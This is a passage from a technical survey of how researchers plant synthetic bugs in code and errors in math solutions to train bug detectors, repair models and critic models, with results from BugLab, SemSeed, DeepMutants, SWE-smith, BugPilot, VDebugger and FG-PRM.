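|---|---|---|---|
| Vasic and colleagues | Two pointers on an LSTM | 82.4% | 65.7% |
| Hellendoorn and colleagues, up to 250 tokens | Two pointers on a recurrent network | 71.8% | 44.4% |
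| Hellendoorn and colleagues, up to 250 tokens | GREAT | 80.1% | 76.4% |
| Kanade and colleagues | Two pointers on an LSTM | 79.3% | 56.9% |
| Kanade and colleagues | CuBERT | 95.5% | 90.8% |

Results from different test sets aren't comparable. Nearly the same recurrent model scored from 44% to 66% on location and repair in tests by three groups, even though they all seeded the same kind of bug in code from the same corpus. Hellendoorn and colleagues think their baseline scored lower partly because they removed duplicate code. The groups also sampled differently. Vasic and colleagues made a training pair for every use of a variable, which gives long functions more weight, while Hellendoorn and colleagues made at most three pairs per function and Kanade and colleagues made one.

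CuBERT kept its lead on Hellendoorn and colleagues' test set, where it located and repaired 82.9% of the bugs, against 73.8% for the best of their own models. Its first stage of training seems to explain the lead. In a simpler test, where the task was only to detect whether a function contained a variable misuse, CuBERT was right 95.2% of the time, against 78.3% for a Transformer trained only on seeded bugs. That Transformer was also much smaller, because the seeded data seemed insufficient to train one of CuBERT's size. With a third of the seeded examples and only two passes over them, CuBERT still reached 91.4%.

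Kanade and colleagues also seeded other bugs. CuBERT detected wrong operators with 92.5% accuracy and swapped operands with 93.4%. It did best, at 98.1%, at detecting functions to which the injector had attached a different function's description.

### Tests built by the same injector

DeepBugs' accuracy on seeded bugs and the results in the table of pointer models come from test sets built with the same kinds of edits as the training sets, and with equal numbers of buggy and bug-free examples. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) identifies this as a general pattern in the field. Such tests show whether a detector has learned to recognise one injector's edits in unfamiliar code, but not whether natural bugs look like those edits or how many false alarms the detector would raise in a project where nearly every function is correct.

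Inspecting DeepBugs' warnings partly answered both questions. Vasic and colleagues also tried their model on real changes from software projects, where it located only 21.9% of the bugs, compared with 71% of the seeded ones. Part of the gap may exist because the wrong variable in each seeded bug was chosen at random, which often produces odd-looking code. Hellendoorn and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't select their seeded bugs for difficulty, and that programmers are more likely to overlook a mix-up between variables with similar names, types or uses.

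## Injectors that learn which bugs to plant

The detectors described so far learned mostly from bugs that a program had picked at random, and many random bugs are too easy to teach a detector much. Take the theatre function again:

```python
def can_book(seats, taken, group):
    free = max(seats - taken, 0)
    return group <= free
```

Three of its 23 mutants contain `taken - taken`, `seats - seats` or `group <= group`, which look wrong whatever the function is for, but changing `<=` to `<` leaves a line that would be normal in another program. A uniformly random injector picks all 23 equally often, but a detector learns little from bugs that it already finds. Its loss is typically the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the right answer. The loss is 2.3 if that probability is 0.1, but 0.01 if it is 0.99, in which case the example barely changes the model.

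Richter and Wehrheim measured how much training on easy bugs hurts a detector. They trained the same small detector on two sets of wrong-operator bugs in Java, which differed only in how the injector chose replacements. In the "weak" set, any binary operator could replace any other. The "strong" set followed the stricter rules of mutation testing, which swap, for example, one comparison for another. The detector trained on weak bugs scored 89.0% on new weak bugs, but only 66.5% on strong ones and 53.9% on real operator bugs and their fixes, where guessing would score about 50%. Training on strong bugs raised the score on the real ones to 59.7%, which is still poor.

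### BugLab's selector and detector

In BugLab, Allamanis and colleagues trained a second model to make this choice. The selector reads a correct function and picks one of the rewrites that the four rule classes allow. The detector reads the result and has to locate the bug and undo it. Ideally, the detector would train on the hardest possible rewrite of every function:

$$\min_\theta\; E_{s \sim C}\left[\max_{\langle \ell,\rho\rangle \in R_s} L_{D_\theta}\!\left(s[\rho]_\ell,\ \langle \ell,\rho^{-1}\rangle\right)\right]$$

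Here $C$ is a collection of code that the method assumes to be correct, $s$ is a function drawn from it, and $E$ is the average over such draws. The detector $D_\theta$ has weights $\theta$ and loss $L_{D_\theta}$. As before, $R_s$ is the set of possible rewrites (now including one that changes nothing), $s[\rho]_\ell$ is the rewritten function, and $\langle \ell,\rho^{-1}\rangle$ is the repair.

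Finding the maximum would mean running the detector on every rewrite of every function. The functions in one of the test sets allow 130 rewrites on average, so this is impractical. The selector $S_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, approximates the maximum. It gives each rewrite a probability, $S_\phi(\ell,\rho \mid s)$, and BugLab samples from these probabilities. The objective therefore weights the loss on each rewrite by its probability:

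$$\max_\phi \min_\theta\; E_{s \sim C}\Big[\sum_{\langle \ell,\rho\rangle \in R_s} S_\phi(\ell,\rho \mid s)\; L_\theta(s,\ell,\rho)\Big],$$

where $L_\theta(s,\ell,\rho)$ is short for the detector's loss in the first formula.

Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the detector's loss and $\phi$ to raise it. If the selector always picked the hardest rewrite, the sum would equal the maximum in the first formula. Both models predict a rewrite, so they have the same architecture. Developers discard the selector after training.

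### How the selector learns

The detector can learn by ordinary gradient descent, because a small change in $\theta$ makes a small change in its loss. The selector can't learn from that loss in the same way, because its probabilities are used only to draw a rewrite, which a program then applies to the text. A small change in $\phi$ gives either the same rewrite or a completely different one, so the loss doesn't show which way to adjust $\phi$. Microsoft Research's *Finding and fixing bugs with deep learning* contrasts this with generative adversarial networks, in which a generator is trained to fool a discriminator. When such a generator produces images, the pixel values vary continuously, so the discriminator's gradient can pass back to the generator.

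BugLab gets around the problem by giving the selector a classification task of its own. In simplified form, training repeats four steps:

1. The selector samples k = 5 rewrites for each function. A program applies each one to a separate copy, records the repair, and adds the unaltered function as an example with no bug.
2. The detector trains on these examples.
3. The updated detector computes its loss on each of the five rewrites. The rewrite with the highest loss becomes the selector's target.
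4. The selector reads the unaltered function and trains to give the target a higher probability. This step compares only the five sampled rewrites and ignores the rest.

Suppose the selector samples these five rewrites of `can_book` (the probabilities are invented):

| Rewrite | Probability the detector gives to the right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| `seats` → `taken` in line 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
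| `<=` → `>` in line 3 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| `taken` → `group` in line 2 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| `free` → `seats` in line 3 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| `<=` → `<` in line 3 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The change to `<` becomes the target, so the selector picks it more often. The detector then trains on more bugs of this kind and gets better at detecting them, until some other rewrite has the highest loss.

The hardest of five sampled rewrites may be much easier to detect than the hardest one available. With 130 possible rewrites and a selector that still chose uniformly, the five samples would have only a 4% chance of including the hardest one. The objective also doesn't check that a rewrite is really a bug, so it can reward harmless edits. Allamanis and colleagues found signs of such edits in BugLab's output.

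### What BugLab gained on real bugs

Allamanis and colleagues trained on about 3,400 popular Python packages and tested on two sets. RandomBugs has 761,445 functions from 600 other packages, with up to nine randomly seeded bugs for each unaltered function. PyPIBugs has 2,374 real bugs. To build it, they searched the histories of the packages in the Python Package Index for changes that exactly matched one of their rewrite rules and were the only code change in the file. They found about 9,000 candidates. One of the researchers then read each change and its commit message, and rejected anything that didn't look like a bug fix, such as a new default setting.

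PyPIBugs is a fairly favourable test for BugLab because it contains only bugs that BugLab's rules could have planted. But programmers had missed these bugs in their own checks and committed them, so they are probably harder to find than the average mistake.

The table gives results for the version of BugLab that uses a graph neural network. An answer on a buggy function counts as correct only if both the location and the repair are right. RandomBugs also contains unaltered functions, for which the correct answer is "no bug". The last column shows how often the detector reported no bug in the corrected versions of the PyPIBugs functions.

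| Training bugs | RandomBugs | PyPIBugs | Corrected code passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of random bugs | 62.4% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| Fresh random bugs throughout training | 69.4% | 21.2% | 47.5% |
| Bugs from the learned selector | 69.6% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Learned selector and augmented code | 70.3% | 26.4% | 32.6% |

On random bugs, nearly all of the improvement came from seeding fresh bugs throughout training, and learning which ones to seed added almost nothing. On real bugs, the model trained on fresh random bugs found and repaired 21.2%, and the learned selector added 3.0 points, or about 70 bugs. With GREAT instead of the graph network, the selector added 3.4 points. The last row also includes augmentation, which varies the code by renaming variables, deleting comments, mirroring comparisons and swapping if/else branches. Augmentation helped the graph network but slightly reduced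 GREAT's accuracy on real bugs, so the selector's gain is more dependable.

Finding the bug was much harder than fixing it. The best detector located 33.5% of the real bugs, but chose the right repair for 72.0% of them when given the location.

The learned selector also made false alarms more common. The detector passed 47.5% of the corrected functions with fresh random bugs, but only 32.9% with the learned selector. It did rank its warnings better by confidence, as the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all confidence thresholds, rose from 0.108 to 0.160.

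BugLab also outperformed CuBERT, which was trained on random bugs, on a test of 1,278 real variable misuses and an equal number of bug-free functions. When Allamanis and colleagues set CuBERT's threshold so that it caught as many bugs as BugLab, 61% of CuBERT's warnings were correct, compared with 74% of BugLab's.

Precision was far lower on ordinary code, where bugs are rare. Allamanis and colleagues ran their best detector on the 4,000 most downloaded packages, and only 19 of its 1,000 warnings were real bugs. One was in Apache TinkerPop, where the code checked `write_partition` before using `read_partitions`. The team reported 11 of the bugs to the projects, and six of the fixes had been merged by the time the paper was published. Most of the false alarms concerned literals. Many of these were default settings, such as how often to retry a network request, where another value would have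 been just as correct. The team suspects that many of the selector's changes to literals also replaced one correct value with another.

### Hard bugs and realistic bugs

The selector learned to plant slightly harder bugs. Allamanis and colleagues saved copies of it during training, had each copy plant 10,000 bugs, and tested one fixed detector on all of them. The detector located and repaired 64.2% of the bugs from a selector trained for half a day, and 60.5% of those from one trained for six and a half days.

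These bugs were distributed differently from real ones. Swapped arguments made up 23.8% of the selector's bugs but 11.9% of PyPIBugs, and wrong literals made up 12.4% against 3.7%. Wrong comparisons were underrepresented, at 7.4% against 17.1%. Allamanis and colleagues conclude that the selector's bugs are hard to find but not necessarily realistic. This is unsurprising, since the selector learns only from the detector's losses and never from real bugs. Allamanis and colleagues later found that a graph network trained on BugLab's bugs also did much worse on real ones.

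### SemSeed: imitating real fixes

At the 2021 software engineering conference ESEC/FSE, Jibesh Patra and Michael Pradel, who had also worked on DeepBugs, presented a more direct way to make planted bugs realistic. Their injector, SemSeed, reverses real bug fixes and plants similar bugs in other code.

One of their examples starts from a JavaScript fix that changed `process.platform !== 'win32'` to `process.platform === 'darwin'`. SemSeed handles it in three steps:

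1. Turn the fix into a pattern. SemSeed replaces names and literals with placeholders, which gives the rule "change `id1.id2 === lit1` to `id1.id2 !== lit2`".
2. Find a suitable place. Both `item.errCode === -1` and `process.arch === 'x64'` have the right form, but only the second is also about the machine that the program runs on. To tell them apart, SemSeed turns each name and literal into a vector with FastText, a method similar to Word2Vec, and compares it with its counterpart in the original fix. It plants a bug only where the average similarity reaches a threshold.
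3. Fill in what is missing. The correct code contains nothing to put in place of `lit2`. SemSeed asks which token is to `'x64'` as `'win32'` is to `'darwin'`, by computing

$$\text{emb}(\texttt{'x64'}) + \text{emb}(\texttt{'win32'}) - \text{emb}(\texttt{'darwin'}),$$

where emb gives a token's vector. It does the same for `arch` and `process`, averages the three results, and looks for the nearest token among those in the file and the 1,000 most common ones. This gives `'x86'`, so the planted bug is `process.arch !== 'x86'`.

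The third step matters because 62% of the patterns need a token that the correct code doesn't contain.

Patra and Pradel collected 3,600 one-line bug fixes from 100 popular projects. They used the 2,880 oldest as patterns and checked whether SemSeed could recreate the 720 newer bugs exactly. SemSeed can recreate a bug only if an older fix has the same pattern and any missing token is among its candidates. Only 53 of the newer bugs met these conditions, and SemSeed recreated 47 of them. A version that did not use meaning and picked missing tokens at random recreated 16.

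When trained on SemSeed's bugs instead of random edits, DeepBugs found 53% of 412 real bugs, up from 7%, with roughly the same precision at a confidence threshold of 0.5. Most of the real bugs were wrong operands. SemSeed planted about 515,000 bugs for this training, compared with 3.7 million random ones. In a loop that runs while `i < coordinates.length`, for instance, SemSeed replaced `length` with `offsetHeight`, which also names a dimension. DeepBugs' own injector used `enableClickBuster`, an unrelated name from the same file.

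### DeepMutants: replacements that fit the context

Richter and Wehrheim needed no collection of past fixes. DeepMutants uses a masked language model, a model that fills in hidden tokens, to choose replacements that look natural where they stand. The injector picks a random location of the right type, hides the token there, and asks the model for the probability of every possible replacement. If $t$ is the original token and $V$ the set of allowed tokens, it samples a replacement $v \neq t$ with probability

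$$q(v) = \frac{P(v)}{\sum_{u \in V,\, u \neq t} P(u)},$$

where $P$ is the model's probability given the surrounding code.

Suppose the injector hides `free` in the last line of `can_book`, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.70 to `free`, 0.20 to `seats`, 0.07 to `taken` and 0.03 to `group`. After removing `free` and rescaling, the injector picks `seats` 67% of the time and `group` 10% of the time. A uniform injector would pick each of the three equally often, so it would write the obviously pointless `group <= group` a third of the time.

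DeepMutants trains its language model alongside the detector. At first the model's replacements are almost random and the bugs are easy, but they get harder as it learns what normal code looks like. BugLab's training also gets harder over time, but because its injector learns from the detector's failures. DeepMutants' language model learns only to restore the original token.

Richter and Wehrheim compared this with fresh random mutants, using the same detector architecture, on real Java bugs:

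| Real bugs | Test size | Located after random mutants | Located after contextual mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong binary operator | 171 | 35.6% | 43.3% |
| Variable misuse | 118 | 18.5% | 32.5% |
| Wrong function called | 839 | 3.9% | 8.7% |

The "random" operator mutants followed the stricter rules of mutation testing. The gain on real variable misuses is large, but amounts to only about 17 more bugs. On seeded variable misuses, the detector trained on contextual mutants did worse, locating 48.5% of them against 85.1% for the one trained on random mutants. A developer who compared the two on a conventional test set would therefore have picked the one that was worse at finding real bugs. Further training on two million random mutants raised the contextual detector's score on seeded misuses to 85.1%, but cut its score on real ones to 24.5%. The same training improved its results on real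 operator bugs, however, so random mutants are not always harmful.

A later version covered Java, JavaScript and Python. Richter and Wehrheim (2022) report in *Learning Realistic Mutations* that this version scored nearly 70% higher at reproducing real bugs than the mutations used in testing.

BugLab, SemSeed and DeepMutants used different detectors and test sets, so their gains don't show which method is best. All three improved the detection of real bugs over random seeding, and the gains from SemSeed and DeepMutants suggest that planted bugs are more useful for training when they are plausible as well as difficult.

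### The same game with reasoning steps

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a generator against a process reward model (PRM). The generator rewrites a correct step of a mathematical solution, and the PRM judges whether the new step is correct. A program that uses no language model supplies the true label by comparing the step with the reference solution. The generator's reward is 1 if a wrong step fools the PRM, 0 if the PRM catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct, which discourages harmless changes. Both models learn by reinforcement learning, which needs no gradient through the text. Juneja and colleagues report that guiding other models' solutions with the trained PRM gave accuracy 3.4 points higher on average than using the best competing PRM, and up to 5.3 points higher on benchmarks unlike the training data. They attribute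 the 5.3 points to JEEBench, a set of entrance-exam problems, but their detailed scores show a gain of about 3 points there and about 5 on OlympiadBench.

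## Language models prompted or trained to break working code

A fixed operator makes only the changes its developers wrote into it, whereas a language model can rewrite any part of a program. A model that writes a function from scratch could use the wrong algorithm or miss a requirement, errors that operators can rarely imitate. It could also change functions in several files so that they no longer work together.

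Developers give up some control when they use a model to insert bugs. The model may return the program unchanged, break its syntax, insert two bugs instead of one, or add a comment that reveals the bug. The designs below differ mainly in how much they leave to the model.

### Refilling one part of a program

In *VDebugger*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024) let a model rewrite only one randomly chosen part of a visual program, a short Python program that answers a question about an image by calling other models. For example, a program might answer "Do the skiers wear jackets of the same color?" by finding the skiers, getting the color of each jacket and comparing the results.

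Wu and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama write programs for questions with known answers, and kept the programs that gave the right answer. In each program, they hid a random subtree of the syntax tree and asked another version of CodeLlama to fill the gap. If the new program gave a wrong answer, they paired it with the original for training and labeled the refilled span as the location of the error.

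The difficulty is that a competent model usually restores working code. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, only 3.7% of attempts on TallyQA (a set of counting questions) produced a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues therefore introduced mask-best sampling. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, and $i^*$ is the most likely token, the method sets the probability of $i^*$ to zero and rescales the rest:

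$$p_i^{(\text{tail})} = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_{i^*}} \quad \text{for } i \neq i^*.$$

Mask-best sampling excludes the model's most likely token. To keep the code readable, it does this only where that token's probability exceeds the runner-up's by less than 0.9, and only for a limited number of tokens. If the model gives a closing bracket 0.97 and the next option 0.01, the bracket remains available. If it gives `free` 0.70 and `seats` 0.20, the method excludes `free` and chooses `seats` two times in three. DeepMutants uses nearly the same calculation, but it excludes the original token instead of the most likely one, and replaces only one token.

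This raised the share of attempts that produced a wrong answer to 38.9% on TallyQA. On the three other datasets, it rose from between 15% and 25% to between 41% and 46%. Wu and colleagues also sorted 200 of the injected errors by hand. Many of the errors from greedy decoding used a variable before the program had created it, a superficial mistake that running the program exposes at once. Mask-best sampling produced more varied and complex errors. The team combined the output of both methods into 47,678 pairs.

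Some of the "correct" programs in these pairs were wrong, because a faulty program can reach the right answer by luck. In hand checks of 100 programs per dataset, 13% to 19% were wrong for three of the datasets and 40% for NLVRv2, which has only two possible answers.

### Asking for a bug

The most obvious approach is to give a model a working function and ask it to plant a bug. In SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues did this with OpenAI's o3-mini. They asked for a subtle logical bug that would break existing tests, and each prompt included three suggestions drawn at random from a list of nine, such as mishandling an empty list or starting a loop at the wrong index. They also told the model not to add comments about the bug, because it otherwise tended to point the bug out.

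About 56% of the model's results broke a test, compared with 40% of the rule-made candidates. But the model changed a median of only three lines, against five for the rules, although it was free to change more. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a self-play successor to *SWE-RL*, reports the same problem, with plain prompting producing superficial one-line bugs.

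A more demanding prompt can produce harder bugs, but they may all be similar. In the BugInstruct arm of *BugPilot*, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4 had to plant a bug that a person could diagnose only with a debugger. The prompt suggested tricks such as letting two functions share an object that one of them modifies. Most of the resulting bugs involved either inconsistent stored state or this kind of sharing, a much narrower mix than in real projects.

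BugFarm instead chooses where the bug goes and leaves the change itself to the model. Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, designed it to exploit a weakness of Transformer-based detectors. A Transformer's attention weights determine how much each token contributes to its representation of the code. Changing a token with little weight should barely alter that representation, so a detector should have difficulty detecting the change.

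BugFarm runs a neural network on a correct Java method, averages the attention that each token receives, and identifies the 10% of statements that receive the least. It numbers the statements and asks GPT-3.5 for up to three bugs that change only the selected ones. It then discards any mutant that doesn't parse or whose changed statements now exceed the attention threshold. Ibrahimzada and colleagues ran the projects' tests on the 35,359 mutants that compiled and found that 30,242 (85.5%) were bugs. For two earlier neural injectors, LEAM and μBERT, the share was about 60%.

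Detectors trained on other planted bugs missed more of BugFarm's. One trained on LEAM's bugs missed 58.5% of BugFarm's bugs, compared with 41.7% of μBERT's. The gap was smaller for detectors trained on real bugs, one of which missed 38.9% of BugFarm's bugs and 38.7% of μBERT's. However, these detectors were only 49% to 58% accurate on any of the planted bugs, so they are a poor measure of how hard the bugs are to detect.

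A bug that receives little attention from a network can still be obvious to a person. In the BugFarm paper's main example, a method should build and return a collection, but the tool's version sets it to `null` at the start and returns `null` at the end.

Ibrahimzada and colleagues recommend using these bugs only for evaluation, and did not train a detector on them. They argue that because the buggy code's representation is so close to that of correct code, training on it wouldn't help and might make a detector worse at finding other bugs. This isn't obviously right, because BugLab's selector also favors bugs that its detector misses, and training on those bugs improved the detection of real ones.

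### Learning from people's mistakes

Developers can also train the injector on bugs that people actually made. Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, first fine-tuned models to read a correct program and write out a buggy version in full. The models often returned the program unchanged. The team had more success when it trained a model to write a diff, which marks removed lines with a minus and added lines with a plus:

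```diff
 def can_book(seats, taken, group):
     free = max(seats - taken, 0)
-    return group <= free
+    return group < free
```

A buggy program is nearly identical to the correct one, so a model that writes it out in full mostly copies, and it produces no bug if it also copies the few tokens it should have changed. Szalontai and colleagues train their model on diffs instead, each with at least one removed line and one added line, so the model learns to include an edit. A diff also records the bug's location and repair directly. However, the researchers prefer diffs based on preliminary trials and give no measured comparison with full programs.

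The training pairs came from Project CodeNet, a collection of answers to programming problems. Each pair consists of a rejected and an accepted answer by the same person to the same problem, and the two must be at least 70% similar. The team put all the code into a standard format so that layout differences wouldn't count as edits, and removed pairs with very large changes. To exclude harmless changes such as `a + b` to `b + a`, they also sorted the characters of the removed and added lines and dropped pairs whose sorted lines were too similar. This filtering left 10,310 pairs, on which they fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter WizardCoder.

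The trained injector wrote ten diffs for each of 3,438 correct programs. The team removed duplicates, harmless changes, code that didn't parse and programs that had changed too much, which left 12,629 bugs, or 37% of the samples. The median bug changes three lines. The similarity filters keep the edits small, so this injector is unlikely to produce errors in the choice of algorithm.

Another way to use real bugs is to describe them in words first. In a variant of *SWE-at-Scale*, whose basic version learns to reverse real fixes, one model describes the intended change and another makes it. The second model receives the description as ordinary editing instructions that don't mention a bug, to reduce the influence of what it has learned about how bugs look.

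In the Princeton thesis *Scaling Code Repair with LLM-Generated Synthetic Bugs*, Stepanewk (2025) supplies knowledge of real bugs in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. The pipeline learns a taxonomy of bugs from existing data instead of using hand-written categories. For each correct snippet, it retrieves the most relevant categories and shows the model a few example bugs as diffs. These examples made the inserted bugs more realistic and complex. A million inserted bugs cost less than $1,000, or under a tenth of a cent each, well below the price of SWE-smith's cheapest model-written candidates.

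### Mistakes made in ordinary work

Models also make mistakes without being asked to, and developers can collect these. In SWE-smith's "rewrite" method, a program removes the body of one function from a file, and the model rewrites the function from its signature and description. The prompt doesn't mention bugs. In another method, the model sees a past change to the project and tries to undo it in the current code.

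| Task given to the model | Candidates that broke a test | Median lines edited | Model fees per usable bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a bug in a function | 56.0% | 3 | 0.7 cents |
| Write the function from scratch | 35.0% | 24 | 11.2 cents |
| Undo a past change | 33.8% | 14 | 16.4 cents |

The last column shows the cost per candidate divided by the share of candidates that broke a test. Bugs from rewriting a function cost about 16 times as much as bugs the model was asked to introduce, partly because the model often rewrites the function correctly.

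None of the three tasks reliably spreads a fault over several files. To get multi-file bugs, Yang and colleagues merged two to five existing bugs from the same part of a project, but this gives several independent faults rather than one that depends on how the files interact. FeatAdd, the feature-adding arm of *BugPilot*, comes closer to producing an interaction fault. If its agent adds a feature without breaking any test, the agent has to keep changing the code until one fails.

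FeatAdd's changes touch 4.2 files on average and add a net 416 lines, compared with 1.3 files and 12 lines for BugInstruct. Its mix of bug types is also closer to that of real projects. But FeatAdd's bugs are much less useful for teaching a critic to locate errors. A diff against the original code shows everything the agent changed, and most of that is the new feature, which may be correct. Undoing the whole change removes the feature along with the bug, so developers would need a separate, minimal repair to know which lines were at fault.

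Self-play can also produce unrequested mistakes. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, a single model learns both to inject bugs and to repair them, and its failed repairs become new bugs for it to solve. *SWE-growth* (2026) uses separate models for the two roles and adds a fixed "teacher", which attempts each bug with the same budget as the model learning to repair. The teacher presumably helps distinguish useful hard bugs from practically unfixable ones.

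### What repair models gained

Most of this data was built for repair, where the model can assume the code has a bug. *BugPilot* compares the sources most directly. It trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B on 5,621 successful repairs of existing bugs, then trained a separate version on about 1,200 more repairs from each source. It tested each version three times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. One source, R2E-Gym, makes bugs by reverting changes that people wrote.

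| Source of the extra bugs | Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on these bugs | Trained model's score on real issues |
|---|---|---|
| No extra bugs | n/a | 49.9% |
| BugInstruct | 54.6% | 49.9% |
| SWE-smith | 65.9% | 50.5% |
| R2E-Gym | 63.5% | 50.7% |
| FeatAdd | 41.4% | 51.9% |

BugInstruct's bugs were harder for Claude than SWE-smith's, but training on them gave no improvement, so difficulty alone was not enough to make the bugs useful for training. FeatAdd did best, but it beat R2E-Gym by only about six issues out of 500. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the same kind of training on FeatAdd's bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%. Reinforcement learning on them raised it to 42.2%.

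On its own, this is weak evidence that unrequested mistakes make better training data. But SWE-smith's results point the same way, since training on rewritten functions helped its model more than training on requested bugs did.

Learning from real bugs also seems to work for repair. *Scaling Code Repair with LLM-Generated Synthetic Bugs* reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on the thesis's planted bugs, far exceeded the previously published baseline and nearly matched the same model trained on a human dataset of equal size. Szalontai and colleagues trained four models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on their diff-made bugs, leaving out those based on programs from one of the test sets. All four improved considerably on two other sets of bugs. But they compared each model only with its untrained version, so some of the gain may come from training on repair in general rather than from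 the realism of these bugs.

### What critics gained

There is much less evidence on critics. In VDebugger, a critic model judges the program and locates any error, and a separate "refiner" model rewrites the part the critic points to. Both models also see a record of each line the program executed and how it changed the variables.

Wu and colleagues expected a critic trained only on planted errors to do poorly on natural ones, so they added the 79,612 programs that CodeLlama had got wrong when it first wrote them. These programs outnumbered the planted errors, but nobody had marked where they went wrong. The critic therefore learned from them only to recognise that a program was faulty, and learned to locate errors only from the planted ones.

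On new programs, the critic judged correctness with an average accuracy of 74%, ranging from 67% to 81% across six datasets. The team checked 59 examples by hand and found that the critic had identified the right location in 74% of them. The sample is small, but this is encouraging evidence that learning to locate planted errors carries over to natural ones. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence about the effect of planted errors, because the critic also trained on many natural ones. Without the execution record, average accuracy fell to 66.5%.

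The refiner was much less reliable, fixing 32% of the faulty programs on average and between 10% and 57% depending on the dataset. Together, the two models raised the accuracy of CodeLlama's answers by up to 3.2 percentage points. The critic is considerably better than that gain suggests, because the gain also depends on the refiner.

Detectors of security vulnerabilities are critics too, and several groups have trained them on flaws written by language models. *VulScribeR* (2024) retrieves examples of vulnerable code to guide a model as it inserts flaws into other code. Adding the altered code to the training data raised the detectors' average F1 by 30.8%. *AVIATOR* (2025) divides the injection among several model-driven steps. In its own tests, it reports gains of 21.8% over no added data and 2.9% over VulScribeR's method.

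Some of these gains come from balancing the data, since vulnerable code is rare in most training sets. On PrimeVul, a large dataset of real and more complex vulnerabilities, VulScribeR's best method beat training without added data by 22.8%, but beat random oversampling, which repeats existing vulnerable examples, by only 3.9%. On the other datasets, inserted flaws beat oversampling by 15.4%, and adding more than 5,000 of them still helped when further oversampling did not.

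Critics that review general code changes may need more improvement. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five language models as code reviewers and found that F1 fell from 0.847 to 0.066 when the test contained only real pull requests (proposed changes to a project). The full test also included planted bugs, which came one at a time and changed a median of five lines. The models did about 15 times worse on large changes than on small ones, so the amount of code to read may explain much of the drop.

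## Language models prompted to corrupt steps in mathematical solutions

Since 2023, several teams have used language models to inject errors into written mathematical solutions, usually by showing a model a correct solution and asking for a particular kind of mistake. Fixed rules can change a number in an equation, but they can't easily write a step that misreads the question or cites an invented theorem. Written solutions also lack the syntax trees and tests that error injectors for code can use, because their steps mix equations with sentences and usually only the final answer is easy to check by computer.

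### Perturbed equations in REFINER

In *REFINER*, Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) tried both rules and prompting to corrupt solution steps. Their critic reads a word problem and the equations another model proposes, then writes a short comment saying, for example, that the operator in equation #0 is incorrect.

A rule-based program made training data by omitting, replacing or adding parts of correct equations. Because the program made each change itself, it could fill in a template with the kind of error and its position. Word problems had three kinds of error: a wrong number, a wrong operator and a missing operator. The same approach worked for some tasks outside mathematics. For instance, the program replaced "You shouldn't" with "It's good" in statements of moral norms.

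For the prompted version, GPT-3.5 received a problem, its correct equation, an error type and a few examples, and wrote an incorrect equation. It produced 30,000 incorrect equations for word problems.

Paul and colleagues tested the critics by letting a small solver revise its equations in response to the critics' comments. On SVAMP, a set of word problems, the solver got 47.2% of the equations right with the critic trained on rule-made errors and 44.1% with the one trained on GPT-3.5's errors. It got 39.8% without a critic at test time and 66.0% with perfect feedback. Rule-made errors probably worked slightly better because a short equation can go wrong in only a few ways, which rules can cover. The critic failed to give correct feedback on equations with several mistakes.

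### Six kinds of error in FG-PRM

For FG-PRM, Li and colleagues prompt a language model to corrupt whole written steps with six kinds of error. A reader can detect three of them by checking the step against the question or earlier steps, but needs outside knowledge or a calculator to detect the other three. The examples below come from their paper.

| Kind of error | What the step does | Example |
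|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | Contradicts information in the question | The question says that someone gave away 2 apples, and the step says 3 |
| Logical inconsistency | Contradicts an earlier step | An earlier step says that a week has 7 days, and the next multiplies 24 hours by 6 |
| Instruction inconsistency | Doesn't do what the question asks | The question asks for the total cost of two purchases, and the step finds their average |
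| Calculation error | Gets a calculation wrong | 12 × 1.25 = 17 |
| Factual inconsistency | Contradicts a real-world fact | 1 mile = 1.5 kilometres |
| Fabrication | Relies on something that nobody can verify | A "Chrono Vector" discovery requires a new formula for the cross product |

The same mistake can be classified differently depending on where the correct information appeared. For example, miscopying a price from the question is a context inconsistency, while miscopying a subtotal from an earlier step is a logical inconsistency.

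### Choosing a step and corrupting it

Some steps can't contain every kind of error. A step that only adds two numbers, for example, has no real-world fact to get wrong. FG-PRM therefore begins by having a language model judge whether a given step is suitable for a given kind of error. The model reads the question and the correct solution up to that step, along with a rule for the kind in question:

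- For a calculation error, the step must contain a calculation or a formula.
- For a context inconsistency, it must repeat information from the question.
- For a logical inconsistency, it must repeat information that appears in an earlier step but not in the question.
- For a factual inconsistency, it must state a real-world fact that the solution hasn't mentioned before.

The model explains its judgement and then answers yes or no.

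If the answer is yes, Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, receives the question, the correct steps before the chosen one, and an instruction to continue the solution with a wrong step of the required kind. Further instructions are meant to keep out other kinds of error. For instance, a calculation error must use the right values from the question and get only the result wrong, and a fabrication must not contradict well-known facts.

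The prompt includes two demonstrations, each with a question, some correct steps, an explanation of the error and the corrupted step. The instructions are to introduce subtle errors, but not all of the demonstrated errors are subtle, since one gives $7,800 as the sum of $750 and $20.

Li and colleagues used this procedure to make 12,000 instances from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and another 12,000 from MATH. They prompted for each kind of error separately to keep the kinds balanced, at about 2,000 instances of each per dataset. The balance ensures that a critic is trained on enough of the rarer kinds, but it doesn't reflect how often each kind occurs in real solutions, where calculation errors are much more common than invented theorems.

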